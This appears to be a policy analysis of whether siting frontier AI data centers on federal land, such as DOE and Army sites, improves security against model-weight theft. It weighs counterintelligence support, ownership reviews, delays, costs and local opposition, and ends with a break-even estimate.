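An attacker can also reach a utility remotely. The American Security Project describes how Chinese government hackers spent ten months inside the computer network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and drinking water. A similar attack could disrupt a data center on a guarded reservation if the reservation bought its power or water from a local supplier.

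Fiber cables are easier to protect against data theft than against damage. Encryption can make the data useless to someone who taps a cable, but it doesn't help if someone cuts the cable. A second cable on a different route would help keep the site connected, but it would also have to cross land that the developer doesn't control.

The perimeter does not protect staff when they go home at night, often to towns well outside the reservation. RAND describes how attackers can break into employees' homes, steal their laptops or search their devices in hotel rooms. For SL5, it recommends guards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and anyone with access to sensitive material. Staff at a remote site may be easier to find if most of them live in the same small town.

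Many of the people who know the most about a model never need to visit the data center. The draft SL5 standard allows secure offices in places such as San Francisco to connect to data centers elsewhere, and requires the same level of protection at every site. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI models, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these techniques.

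## What federal counterintelligence support adds

A company gets little counterintelligence help just for leasing federal land. Most agencies that do this work protect government secrets, government staff and contractors on sensitive projects. A commercial data center with uncleared staff may have none of these, and would then rely mainly on the FBI, which also helps companies on private land.

A tenant could get more counterintelligence support if DOE or the military promised it in a lease, and an AI company with a defense contract already qualifies for some. But none of the directives and solicitations published so far seems to give tenants this support automatically.

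### Who does what

- The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. It investigates spying for foreign governments anywhere in the country, including the theft of trade secrets from private companies.
- DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence handles spying and insider threats within the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024), it supports the 17 national laboratories and has nearly 30 offices around the country.
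- The Air Force Office of Special Investigations, the Army Counterintelligence Command and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service protect their own services' people, bases and technology.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, runs most federal background investigations and oversees companies that do classified work.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) helps defense contractors protect themselves against hackers, and its AI Security Center works on guidance for AI developers.

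### Why a DOE tenant falls outside the usual rules

The clearest evidence about DOE land is Order 475.3, which the Department of Energy (2026) approved on February 23. It puts the department's counterintelligence office in charge of counterintelligence at "any DOE Federal or contractor facility". Its requirements for companies apply to the contractors that manage laboratories, plants and sites. DOE has to notify anyone else separately if the order applies to them.

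A tenant's data center doesn't fit this well, because a tenant need not be a DOE contractor. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* notes that DOE isn't buying any goods or services under the four solicitations. Amentum would be both a tenant and a contractor, since it belongs to the group that handles liquid nuclear waste at Savannah River, but its waste contract doesn't make its data center part of the waste project.

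An older Department of Energy (DOE) order, *Counterintelligence Program* (2004), had a similar focus. It applied to site management contractors whose contracts included its requirements. The program's first objective was to protect DOE information, which does not include a private company's model weights.

Department of Energy counterintelligence offices have long covered private companies, but only in their role as contractors. The department's *Office of Counterintelligence*, an archived page from 2008, lists the organizations covered by one regional office in Washington State, including Bechtel, CH2M Hill and Fluor, which were cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site.

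The Department of Energy (DOE) could still choose to give a tenant counterintelligence support. At Paducah, its *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* offers site services that the tenant would pay for, though DOE doesn't seem to have said that these include counterintelligence. A tenant could also become a contractor by selling computing to the government. DOE hoped that a data center at Oak Ridge might meet some of the national laboratory's computing needs from October 2028. A contract for that work could have included security terms that the lease lacked.

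The Army plans to use part of the computing at its Fort Bliss and Dugway bases, which gives its counterintelligence officers a reason to protect at least that part. The Air Force does not promise its tenants any government business, so its investigators would have less reason to get involved unless a threat also affected the base.

Counterintelligence officers at a federal site may see the tenant more as a source of risk than as a client. The Oak Ridge terms let DOE share with other agencies what it learned about a company's foreign ties, but did not commit DOE to warn the company about threats to its data center.

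### The services one by one

| Service | Available to any company | Added by federal land | Added by a contract or clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | Unclassified FBI briefings | Nothing automatic | Classified briefings |
| Staff checks | Commercial background checks | Badge or gate checks at some sites | Full federal investigations |
| Insider inquiries | The company's own team, then the FBI | Nothing automatic | Duties to monitor staff and report concerns |
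| Technical sweeps | Private specialists | Nothing automatic | Government teams, mainly for classified rooms |
| Supplier reviews | Public lists of risky companies | Reviews under some leases | Contract rules on equipment |
| Reviews of nearby land purchases | Only if a listed base is close | The same | Nothing |

A data center operator can ask the FBI for a threat briefing wherever it builds, because every field office has staff who work with private companies. The most useful warnings, such as the name of a suspected spy, are often classified. To hear them in full, a company generally needs a few people with security clearances, and a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The Department of Homeland Security can also sponsor people at some critical infrastructure companies that have no federal contract.

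Pentagon contracts have probably given the leading AI developers more access to federal security support than a lease on federal land would. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The NSA offers free cybersecurity services to companies with Pentagon contracts, wherever their buildings are.

**Staff checks.** An ordinary employer can check an applicant's criminal record, past jobs and, with permission, credit history. A federal investigation for a high-level clearance also includes interviews with people who know the applicant, and monitoring continues afterward. At Savannah River, NNSA requires only a badge. The check for that badge may catch someone with a criminal record, but a foreign intelligence service would probably recruit someone without one.

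**Insider inquiries.** Department of Energy (DOE) sites have local working groups on insider threats. Under Order 470.5A (DOE, 2024), members train in basic counterintelligence, help a central team of analysts get local data, and refer concerns to whoever can act on them. To do this for a tenant, a group would need the company's access logs and computer records. An AI developer might not want to share these because they could reveal what it is working on.

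A 1994 law requires federal agencies to tell the FBI immediately if they suspect that classified information has reached a foreign power. The theft of unclassified model weights wouldn't trigger that duty, so the company would have to notice the theft and decide to report it.

**Technical sweeps.** Government teams search for hidden microphones and transmitters, but mostly in places where people handle classified information. Private specialists sell similar searches. RAND recommends regular searches at SL3 and above, so a developer aiming for SL3 would probably have to hire its own team on either kind of land.

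**Supplier reviews.** Bidders at Oak Ridge had to certify that nobody in the project was an "Entity of Concern", a term that covers companies on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's list of firms subject to export restrictions. A private developer can check the same public lists.

The definition also lets the secretary of energy, in coordination with the head of DOE counterintelligence, name a company that poses an "unmanageable threat" even if it isn't on any of those lists. The government could use secret intelligence this way to protect a tenant, though it is hard to judge how often it would. The Oak Ridge certification covered the project's participants, which may not include every maker of a pump or circuit board.

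The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign purchases of land near listed military installations, usually within one mile but within 100 miles for some. Both a tenant on a listed base and a private data center next door benefit from these reviews, as Microsoft's data center did in Cheyenne.

### Foreign owners

A company that wants to do classified work must pass a review of its foreign ownership, control or influence. It reports foreign shareholders with at least 5% of its voting stock, foreign directors, foreign debts and large sources of foreign income. If the government sees a risk, it can still grant access on conditions that depend on how much power the foreign investor has:

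- If the investor can't appoint a director, a board resolution may be enough to keep it away from classified work.
- If it can appoint directors but doesn't control the company, a security control agreement adds independent American directors to oversee security.
- If it does control the company, a special security agreement restricts what the company can see, or the investor hands most of its voting rights to cleared Americans.

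These conditions come with a company clearance, so a tenant that does no classified work would not normally face them. DOE uses other checks for its leases. Bidders at Paducah and Oak Ridge faced the same test of majority domestic ownership and similar reviews for foreign influence. At Oak Ridge, the review would have continued for the life of the lease. At Paducah, DOE's security office also reviews any lease that involves foreign ownership, and a tenant needs written consent to transfer its rights to a company under foreign influence.

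The ownership rule still lets foreign investors own almost half of the company. It is also unclear how DOE applied the rule to Brookfield, its choice for Paducah. ABC News describes Brookfield Asset Management as headquartered in New York, but the firm is incorporated in Canada, and its majority shareholder, Brookfield Corporation, is based in Toronto. DOE may be dealing with an American subsidiary whose investors are mostly American, but it doesn't seem to have said so.

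Canadian ownership is probably not much of a security problem, since Canada is one of America's closest intelligence partners and Brookfield already co-owns Westinghouse, the nuclear reactor company. The other investors deserve more attention. Brookfield launched an AI infrastructure program in November 2025 with Nvidia and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund among its first backers. It is unclear whether any of that money will go to Paducah.

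Portsmouth raises the same question. The company behind the project there, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Japan agreed to finance a huge gas power plant for the area as part of a trade deal. Japan is also an ally, so the risk of deliberate spying by the owner seems low. But Portsmouth was not part of the four 2025 solicitations, and DOE doesn't seem to have published the ownership test it used.

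The other announced developers are American. Amentum is a large federal contractor with long experience of these reviews. Carlyle and the owners of CyrusOne raise money worldwide, so the Army would need to check who the investors in each fund are.

Reviewing the landlord covers only part of the risk, because the AI company that later rents the computers will bring its own investors, staff and suppliers. The government would have to check them too to protect the weights.

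### Foreign staff

DOE's rules on foreign nationals could be a problem for AI companies. Order 475.3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen, which includes green card holders. DOE's counterintelligence office helps vet foreign nationals who need access to DOE sites or unclassified work. It also keeps a list of sensitive countries, whose citizens may face closer checks.

At a laboratory, the senior counterintelligence officer and local managers assess the risks of a request together. If they can't agree, the decision goes to a senior official at headquarters, who discusses it with the laboratory director and the heads of DOE counterintelligence. This process may work well for a visiting physicist but could be very slow for a cooling engineer who has to fix a broken pump that day.

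These rules probably wouldn't fully apply to a building outside the government's gates, such as one on the Oak Ridge parcels. They matter more at Savannah River because of its badge checks. Paducah's future rules are less clear. DOE allowed only US citizens on its December 2025 site tour for bidders, but it might be less strict once the campus opens.

A ban on foreign staff would severely weaken an AI company's research teams. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many of those educated in China have since become citizens or permanent residents. But researchers seldom need to enter a data center, so a ban that covered only entry to the site would mostly affect builders, technicians and suppliers' engineers.

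Nationality is also a crude guide to who is a spy. In 2020 Turab Lookman, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, pleaded guilty to lying about his involvement in a Chinese recruitment program. He was a US citizen, so a rule excluding foreign nationals would not have stopped him.

### Known cases at laboratories and AI companies

Most of what the public knows about counterintelligence comes from its failures and prosecutions. Agencies rarely announce that they persuaded an employee not to spy, and the budget of DOE's counterintelligence office is classified. The public record therefore can't show how much theft the office prevents, but it does give some idea of which parts of counterintelligence are difficult.

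People can carry valuable knowledge abroad without breaking the law. NBC News' *America’s nuclear secrets are vulnerable to fraudsters and spies, watchdog report says* describes research by the private intelligence firm Strider on Chinese scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Many later returned to China, some for as much as $1 million, and helped develop hypersonic missiles, quiet submarines and other weapons. Most of this appears to have been legal. An AI researcher who moves to a foreign competitor could do similar damage, and counterintelligence officers could do little about it unless the researcher took files.

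Investigators can also pursue the wrong person or the wrong charge. In 1999, the government charged Wen Ho Lee, another Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts, but never with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information. The judge apologized to him. A similar mistake at an AI company could drive away many of the researchers the company most needs.

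The best-documented case of insider theft at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than 1,000 files about the company's AI chips and data center software to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google discovered this only in late 2023, and the FBI then searched his home. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026.

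Ding copied files about the equipment inside data centers from his work laptop, without having to break into one. He had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China. Google might have caught him sooner with better monitoring or a tip from the FBI, but the location of its data centers would have made no difference.

Companies don't always tell the government when they are hacked. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and took details about the company's technology. The New York Times reported the following year that OpenAI had not informed the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is better placed to judge, and it can't warn other developers about an attack it doesn't know about.

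### What auditors have found at DOE

The Congressional Research Service (2008) cited estimates that more than 100 reports over 30 years had described weaknesses in DOE's security and counterintelligence. The number partly reflects how much attention nuclear weapons attract, and few private companies get similar scrutiny.

Some of the Energy Department's past security problems would be familiar at an AI company. Between 2005 and 2009, its inspector general found that foreign researchers had taken laptops into a nuclear weapons laboratory. Lobsenz reported that the laboratory's counterintelligence officials had worried that the visitors could use the laptops to get into its internal network.

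The most relevant recent audit, a May 2023 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that DOE had still not fully set up the insider threat program it began in 2014. GAO compared the program with 26 minimum standards for federal agencies and found similar complaints in outside assessments from 2015 to 2022. Among other problems, DOE did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it could not monitor everyone who used them (Defense One, 2023).

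The program also lacked support within the department. According to HSToday, the director of national intelligence told the energy secretary in March 2022 that the official in charge didn't have enough backing to build a dedicated program. Another review team blamed "cultural stovepipes", meaning offices kept to themselves.

In September 2025, DOE moved the program from its security office to its counterintelligence office, whose director now runs it. That should reduce the confusion over who is responsible. But in March 2026, GAO still listed the first of its seven recommendations, on tracking DOE's response to outside reviews, as only partially addressed.

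Auditors have also found weaknesses in the foreign influence reviews used to decide who may lease the land. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy’s Pilot Vetting Process* (2026) examined the reviewing office's work from February 2024 to August 2025. The auditors recommended formal policies and more consistent reviews, and DOE agreed. Oak Ridge and Savannah River opened for bids the month after the audit period ended, so DOE may have carried out its first reviews of data center bidders before it fixed the problems.

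A separate inspection by the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025), published that January, examined allegations that contractor employees were inspecting DOE's counterintelligence program. It also examined an allegation that a contractor employee had received authority to arrange a review ordered by Congress, which may have been a conflict of interest. These allegations are about oversight of the program and don't show that its officers do poor work.

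The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also has persistent gaps in how it assesses risks at contractors and plans its workforce, according to an April 2026 audit described in k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*. A data center that qualified for the agency's help through a classified contract might therefore get less attention than its operator expected.

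### Is early warning worth more than a fence?

Federal counterintelligence support may well add more security than the land itself. A fence mainly delays people who have no right to enter, and more land does little against bribery, extortion and similar methods, which RAND's experts thought very likely to succeed. A timely warning can let a company remove an insider before a theft, cancel an order from a compromised supplier, or close off a network that hackers are preparing to attack. The government may learn of these plans from intercepted messages, foreign informants or other victims, sources that a private security team can't easily replace.

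But this is an argument for closer ties with the government, which a company can have without leasing federal land. The FBI called to warn the Massachusetts utility about the Chinese hackers in its network, even though the utility was not on a federal reservation. The warning came late, but the utility doesn't seem to have known about the hackers until then.

Federal land could offer a more modest benefit, because a counterintelligence officer who already works at Savannah River or Idaho can get to know the tenant's managers, notice odd visitors and hear when someone approaches an employee in the nearby town. Extending an existing office is also cheaper than opening a new one near each private campus. This advantage is more doubtful at Paducah and Portsmouth, where the plants have closed and DOE has fewer secrets left to protect.

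The main objection is that the agencies don't have enough people. Paducah employs about 1,400 workers today, and the developers expect to bring in about 8,000 for construction. Even a well-staffed local office would struggle to vet and watch a workforce that grew so much so quickly. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) warned in December that recent federal workforce changes could leave skill gaps across the department in fiscal 2026. It did not single out the counterintelligence office, but that office also depends on hard-to-replace specialists.

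The FBI is also under pressure. Nearly a quarter of its agents were working on immigration enforcement, according to figures Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025. That share may have changed since, but it shows how quickly priorities can shift. A shortage of FBI agents would affect data centers on both kinds of land, and a tenant counting on federal help might have hired fewer investigators of its own.

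Staff shortages could also support the case for federal sites. If the government can closely protect only a few large data centers, it makes sense to group them near counterintelligence officers already stationed at those sites. Tenants would benefit only if someone assigned those officers to the data centers and paid for them. DOE or the Army could include this in a lease, along with who may see the company's records and how quickly the government must pass on a warning. Neither appears to have announced such terms for any current project.

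## The cost and time of a federal site compared with a private one

Delay is probably the largest cost of using federal land. None of the data centers the government has sought for its land since 2025 seems to have opened by early December 2026, while some large private campuses have opened less than two years after construction began. For a one-gigawatt data center, a few months' delay could cost more than the rent, environmental studies and final cleanup combined. But voters are blocking private data centers in a growing number of places, where a federal site may be quicker.

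### What a federal site adds

| Item | What the developer faces | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA review | Paying for studies and waiting for a decision | Legal limits of one or two years, or half that for a fee |
| Contamination | Surveying the land and building around pollution | None for tenants |
| Lease talks | Agreeing on rent, security and restoration | At least eight months at Fort Bliss and Dugway |
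| Power for a base | Building enough supply to back up the base | Power back within an hour, for at least 14 days |
| Screened labor | Getting workers through government checks | About 8,000 construction workers at Paducah, but no cost |
| Restoration | Removing the buildings before the lease ends | None |
| Policy reversal | Rules that change during the project | Biden's January 2025 order lasted 190 days |

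The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has three levels of review. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip detailed study of a type of project that normally does little harm. An environmental assessment is a shorter study of whether the harm would be significant. If it would be, the agency does a full study, called an environmental impact statement. A 2023 law gives agencies one year for an assessment and two years for a statement, though both deadlines can be extended. Since July 2025, a developer has been able to halve those limits by paying 125% of the review's expected cost.

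Environmental studies are cheap for this industry. GAO reported in 2014 that the Energy Department had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million for an environmental impact statement. The delay matters more, but the Army allowed less than a year for the studies at Fort Bliss, and a company can order equipment while it waits.

Army tenants must complete a report on the environmental condition of the property, as Doran and colleagues explain. Private buyers usually commission a similar survey, so the report adds little cost or time. Contamination makes a bigger difference at former uranium plants such as Paducah, where the tenant has to build around a long government cleanup.

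The Army chose developers for Fort Bliss and Dugway in March 2026. Eight months later it had not finalized either lease, according to EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) and a Fox report carried by the Michigan radio station WHMI. *In These Times* described the Fort Bliss land as already leased, which therefore seems premature.

Federal agreements also require more paperwork than private ones. Doran and colleagues warn that a company that gives the government inaccurate information could face a fraud case or be barred from federal contracts. Being barred could cost a large cloud company far more than the data center's rent.

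Rent is unlikely to decide where a company builds. Even at an assumed price of $50,000 an acre, the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss would be worth about $69 million, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's $38 billion cost estimate for a typical one-gigawatt site. Tenants on Army land can pay rent in construction, labor or goods, so 李's claim that developers pay nothing for the land is true only of cash.

Projects in the Army's November 2026 offer, including the required power plants, must be viable without an Army contribution. In January, the Army asked data center developers for at least 100 megawatts of their own generation. In June, it sought power plants alone, which would normally sell power to the grid but would support the base in an outage, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*.

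Many private developers build their own power plants too, because the grid can't supply them soon enough. The extra cost of building on a base is therefore only for what serves the base itself, such as additional fuel storage and connections. This cost may be modest, since a base presumably needs far less power than a gigawatt data center.

The November water terms could be harder to meet in a desert. Tenants can't draw on local aquifers, and for industrial use they must find and pay for non-drinkable water, such as treated sewage or brackish groundwater. J News Network reports that the Army also wants its large AI data centers to use no more than 15% extra power for cooling and other overhead. A private developer would face such limits only if a state, city or utility imposed them.

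**Screened labor.** Checks at a government gate cost money mainly because so many people have to pass through them. If each of Paducah's 8,000 construction workers lost one paid hour a day to the checks, for 250 days a year at $60 an hour, the cost would be $120 million a year. The time lost, the number of days and the hourly rate are assumptions. The cost would be close to zero if the campus were outside the government's fence, and a private developer that screened its own workers carefully would bear some of it too.

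**Restoration.** The tenant has to finish demolition before the lease expires, which uses up part of the term. But the cost is so far off that it barely affects the decision to build. Assuming that removing a data center would cost $500 million in 25 years and that the company discounts future costs at 8% a year, it would count the removal as $73 million today.

The Army cut its lease terms from 50 years to 25. This may matter more, because companies were expected to invest billions of dollars in each project, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Twenty-five years is several times the useful life of AI chips, but it gives lenders less time to recover the cost of a power plant.

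**Policy reversal.** A company that prepared a bid under Biden's order of January 2025 would have found the rules gone by late July. Trump's order gave no reason, but a White House fact sheet did. It complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements" for data centers on federal land, as quoted in National Law Review's *From Data Centers to Ideology* (2025). (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

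That reversal helped developers, but a later president could end the permitting shortcuts or set strict labor, climate or security terms for new leases. A signed lease is much safer because the government would have to break a contract to change its terms. The risk is therefore greatest for companies still negotiating, including those at Fort Bliss and Dugway.

### The separate cost of high security

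The cost of high-security construction shouldn't count against federal land. A developer that wants shielded rooms, extra checkpoints, constant armed guards and searches for hidden devices will pay roughly the same for them on a farm in Texas as on a DOE reservation. If the Army wants a campus built for Top Secret work, the extra cost comes from the Army's requirements, wherever the campus is built.

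Nobody seems to have published a reliable price for a frontier data center built to the highest security level. Each 1% that security adds to the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site would come to $380 million, so a 5% increase would cost $1.9 billion. Counting this cost for a federal site but not for a private one would make federal land look more expensive than it is.

Even if tenants got federal guards for free, which they currently don't, the saving would be small. Keeping one guard post staffed day and night takes about five full-time people, so twenty posts would need about 100 guards. At an assumed $120,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year, just over 1% of the $900 million a year that Epoch AI estimates for running a one-gigawatt site.

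### What a federal site saves

A private developer often has to persuade a local council to rezone farmland or residential land for industrial use. Federal land is exempt from much of local zoning, though the K-25 parcel at Oak Ridge was not.

Some federal sites already have power lines, but building on federal land doesn't guarantee a connection. Paducah has heavy transmission lines because its former uranium plant needed enormous amounts of power, yet NextEra still plans to upgrade them. A tenant in Idaho would have to arrange its own utility supplies.

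Federal land has one owner, so an agency can offer hundreds of acres in one transaction. Assembling a large private site can mean negotiating with many families, any of whom can refuse to sell or hold out for a higher price. But a federal parcel can be smaller than a private site. 李 reports that Fort Hood had only about 207 acres available, less than a quarter of the area of the private Abilene campus.

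**Permitting shortcuts.** The July 2025 order in the Federal Register offers seven kinds of help with permits, but most of them also apply on private land:

| Shortcut | Does it help on private land? |
|---|---|
| New NEPA exclusions for projects that normally have no significant effect | Only if a project there needs a federal decision |
| No NEPA review for federal aid below half of a project's cost, in most cases | Yes |
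| A public schedule and coordinated reviews under FAST-41, a 2015 permitting law | Yes |
| Faster rules on air, water and toxic waste | Yes |
| A possible nationwide permit for work in wetlands and rivers | Yes |
| Guidance on reusing polluted land | Yes |
| A single endangered species consultation covering ten years of common construction work | Perhaps, but the process starts when agencies identify federal sites |

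The NEPA exclusions are the most valuable benefit for a tenant on federal land, but they mostly remove a burden that comes with using that land. A gigawatt campus with its own gas plant may not qualify for an exclusion, since it could easily have a significant effect on air, water and neighbors. The rule on federal aid doesn't help a tenant whose lease already requires a review.

### The dispute over speed

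The government argues that it can move quickly because it owns the land and controls many of the permits. Trump's order calls for the "expeditious and orderly development of data centers" on federal property. A July 2026 news report, excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), gave another motive, to get around growing local opposition.

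The idea that federal land could speed up construction and improve security is older than the Trump program. *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024), which the Foundation for American Innovation published a month before Biden's order, made this argument and noted that agencies already had experience leasing land for renewable energy projects. It also acknowledged that AI data centers are more complicated because they need more power, specialized staff and stricter security.

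In March 2026, Doran and colleagues, lawyers at Perkins Coie, wrote that building on federal land might be "more difficult and time-consuming than necessary" for an industry growing so fast. Before DOE or the military leases a parcel, it has to consider its own need for the land, existing land use plans, pollution, and the interests of local communities and tribes. The data center and its power plant also need state and federal permits.

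The lawyers did not estimate the delay, and a firm that sells advice on federal rules has some reason to stress how hard those rules are to follow. But their warning fits DOE's schedule so far. In April 2025, DOE hoped to have data centers running on its land by the end of 2027. It now expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031.

### How long the projects have taken

The private dates below come from the companies' own announcements.

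| Site | Offer or announcement | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (DOE) | September 2025 | No developer announced | No date |
| Savannah River (DOE) | Fall 2025 | Lease talks since July 2026 | No date |
| Paducah (DOE) | November 2025 | Developer chosen July 2026 | Whole campus due in 2031 |
| Fort Bliss (Army) | January 2026 | Lease not final in late November 2026 | Planned by September 2027 |
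| Dugway (Army) | January 2026 | Lease not final in late November 2026 | Planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Colossus 1 (private) | June 2024 | 2024, in an old factory | July 2024 |
| Abilene (private) | Mid-2024 | Began June 2024 | First buildings in September 2025 |
| New Carlisle (private) | April 2024 | Began in 2024 | October 2025 |
| Hyperion (private) | December 2024 | Began December 2024 | Construction due to last until 2030 |

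The Abilene data center took about 15 months from groundbreaking to its first working buildings. Amazon's New Carlisle site took 18 months from its announcement. xAI said it built the first phase of Colossus 1, the fastest of the three, in 122 days, but the company started with an empty factory, so most developers couldn't match that on federal or private land.

If Fort Bliss opened on schedule in September 2027, 20 months after the Army's offer, it would be almost as fast as New Carlisle. But about ten months before that date, the Army still had no final lease. Dugway would take at least 32 months even on the Army's schedule.

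Paducah's date is for the whole campus, which makes it look much slower than the private sites. The fairest comparison is with Hyperion, where Meta expected construction to last about six years. Paducah would take between five and six years from the first request for offers. It may be only slightly slower than the private sites if Brookfield can open its first buildings early, as private developers do.

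The table is unfair to federal sites in one way, because it includes early work that private companies usually do in secret. The government publishes its offer before it has a developer, while a private company often announces a project after months of buying land and arranging power. Choosing a developer took DOE about eight months at Paducah and the Army two months.

The list of private projects also leaves out those that failed. A developer that spends a year on a private site and then loses a rezoning vote has lost more time than one that waits eight months for a federal lease.

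### Local opposition

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on November 3, 2026, and in all six votes held earlier that year (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) links the November results to concerns about electricity costs and local control.

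Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, required a public vote on any development above 50 acres or 20 megawatts, which would include every frontier AI data center. Those in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

This is strong evidence that local politics can stop a private project, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole. Opponents probably force votes where they are already strong, and about half of the measures were in Ohio. None was in Texas, which has the Abilene campus, or in Indiana, which has New Carlisle. A developer that faces a ban in one county can still look for another county that is more likely to allow the project.

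National polls suggest that places that welcome data centers may become harder to find. Cook cites an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey in which about three in five adults opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition had risen sharply in about four months and was highest among people under 30. In a March Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed local AI data centers.

Federal land helps most where local rules could obstruct a project. Adams County, Ohio, voted for new zoning rules, but they don't apply in the neighboring county, where DOE's Portsmouth site is located. According to J News Network, SB Energy wants to build a 10-gigawatt campus on and around the former Portsmouth plant. Any part of the campus on nearby private land would have less protection from local rules than the part on DOE's land.

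The government still has to take some account of a site's neighbors. A campus may need power lines, pipelines, roads and water from outside the site, and state regulators have a say over some of these, including the power agreement at Paducah. Local support there seems good. Representative Andy Barr said in the Department of Energy's announcement that local and state officials strongly backed the project.

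Alaskans have been less friendly to the proposals. The data centers proposed there would be near Anchorage, Healy and Fairbanks, according to *Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026). One possible site near Eielson Air Force Base includes a military recreation area that families use. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) notes that local leaders may be unable to stop such projects, and that some feel torn between worried residents and their towns' traditional support for the military.

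On October 29, opponents held a town hall in Fairbanks called "Nobody Asked Us". Families Over Billionaires (2026), in *Alaskans Sound Alarm Over Massive AI Data Center Proposals*, says residents and veterans complained about energy costs, environmental damage and a lack of public input. The group campaigns against these projects, so its account is evidence of what opponents think, but weak evidence of how many Alaskans agree.

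Days later, Alaska elected a governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, and a senator, Mary Peltola, who had both raised concerns about data centers. *Alaska could become more unwelcoming of data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a political scientist who said that both favor caution but are not fundamentally opposed to data centers. A governor can't veto an Air Force lease but could slow state permits, and a senator can press the Pentagon or seek changes in the law.

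Some opponents object to the use of public land itself. Veterans for Public Lands, which former service members founded to protect places such as national parks, has called for a pause on data centers on public land. The group describes itself as nonpartisan (Kime, 2026, *Veterans call for protecting public lands amid data center push*). The Army publicly offered land at nine bases shortly after that call, so the campaign hasn't stopped the leasing program yet.

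El Paso residents complain that they will bear the costs of the Fort Bliss data center without compensation. In These Times points out that protesters can rarely enter a base, which makes it harder to organize against a project there. Keeping the public out helps with security, but overriding local wishes could make a few opponents angry enough to attack the site.

Local opposition to private sites therefore reduces their time advantage over federal land, and in some places reverses it. The size of the effect depends on the developer's best private alternative. A federal site will probably open later than a private one in a county with a friendly council and a ready power connection, but it may well open first if every private site with enough power faces a ban or a long fight.

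### A break-even example

A simple calculation can show how much delay the security benefit of a federal site would justify. The expected benefit is:

years × yearly chance of a major theft × share of that risk needing proximity × fraction the site removes × loss

Suppose a data center holds valuable model weights for five years, with a 5% chance each year of a major theft that would cost $100 billion. Suppose also that a tenth of this risk comes from attackers who need to get physically close, and that a federal site would remove half of that portion. The expected benefit of the federal site is then 5 × 5% × 10% × 50% × $100 billion, or $1.25 billion.

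Suppose the federal site opens six months late, each month of delay costs $0.5 billion, and the site adds $1 billion in other costs. The total cost is $4 billion, more than three times the benefit.

Every input is an assumption. The last column below gives the value of each input at which the two sides would be equal if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Input | Assumption | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
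| Years | 5 | 16 |
| Yearly chance of a major theft | 5% | 16% |
| Share of the risk needing proximity | 10% | 32% |
| Fraction the site removes | 50% | Impossible (160%) |
| Loss from a theft | $100 billion | $320 billion |
| Delay | 6 months | About two weeks |
| Cost of delay | $0.5 billion a month | About $42 million a month |
| Other extra costs | $1 billion | Impossible (below zero) |

Delay is the input most likely to change the answer, since it makes up three-quarters of the cost and varies greatly between sites. With no delay, the cost falls to $1 billion and the federal site is $250 million ahead. If the federal site opened three months before the private one, for example because a local ban held up the private one, it would be $1.75 billion ahead.

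The assumed cost of delay is reasonable for a finished building without power. Spread over six years, the $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site is about $530 million a month. Waiting for a permit may cost less, because the company hasn't yet bought most of the chips. But even at $100 million a month, a six-month delay would bring the total cost to $1.6 billion, which is still more than the benefit.

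The loss is the hardest input to estimate. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the $100 billion is assumed harm from what a rival or hostile state could do with the model. Some people would put the loss far higher, and a loss of $320 billion would justify the six-month delay. Doubling both the yearly chance of theft and the share needing proximity would also justify it, by raising the benefit to $5 billion.

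The 5% chance is little more than a guess, given the lack of confirmed public cases. The 10% share is about half the proportion of RAND's methods that require proximity, but nobody knows how often attackers would use each method.

The assumption that a federal site would remove half of the risk from nearby attackers is generous for most of the parcels on offer. A data center deep inside Idaho's reservation might remove that much, but one beside a public road probably wouldn't. If a parcel at the edge removed only a tenth, the benefit would fall to $250 million, and the site would not be worth its extra $1 billion even with no delay. A site would also remove less of the risk if the developer kept copies of the same weights at less secure sites.

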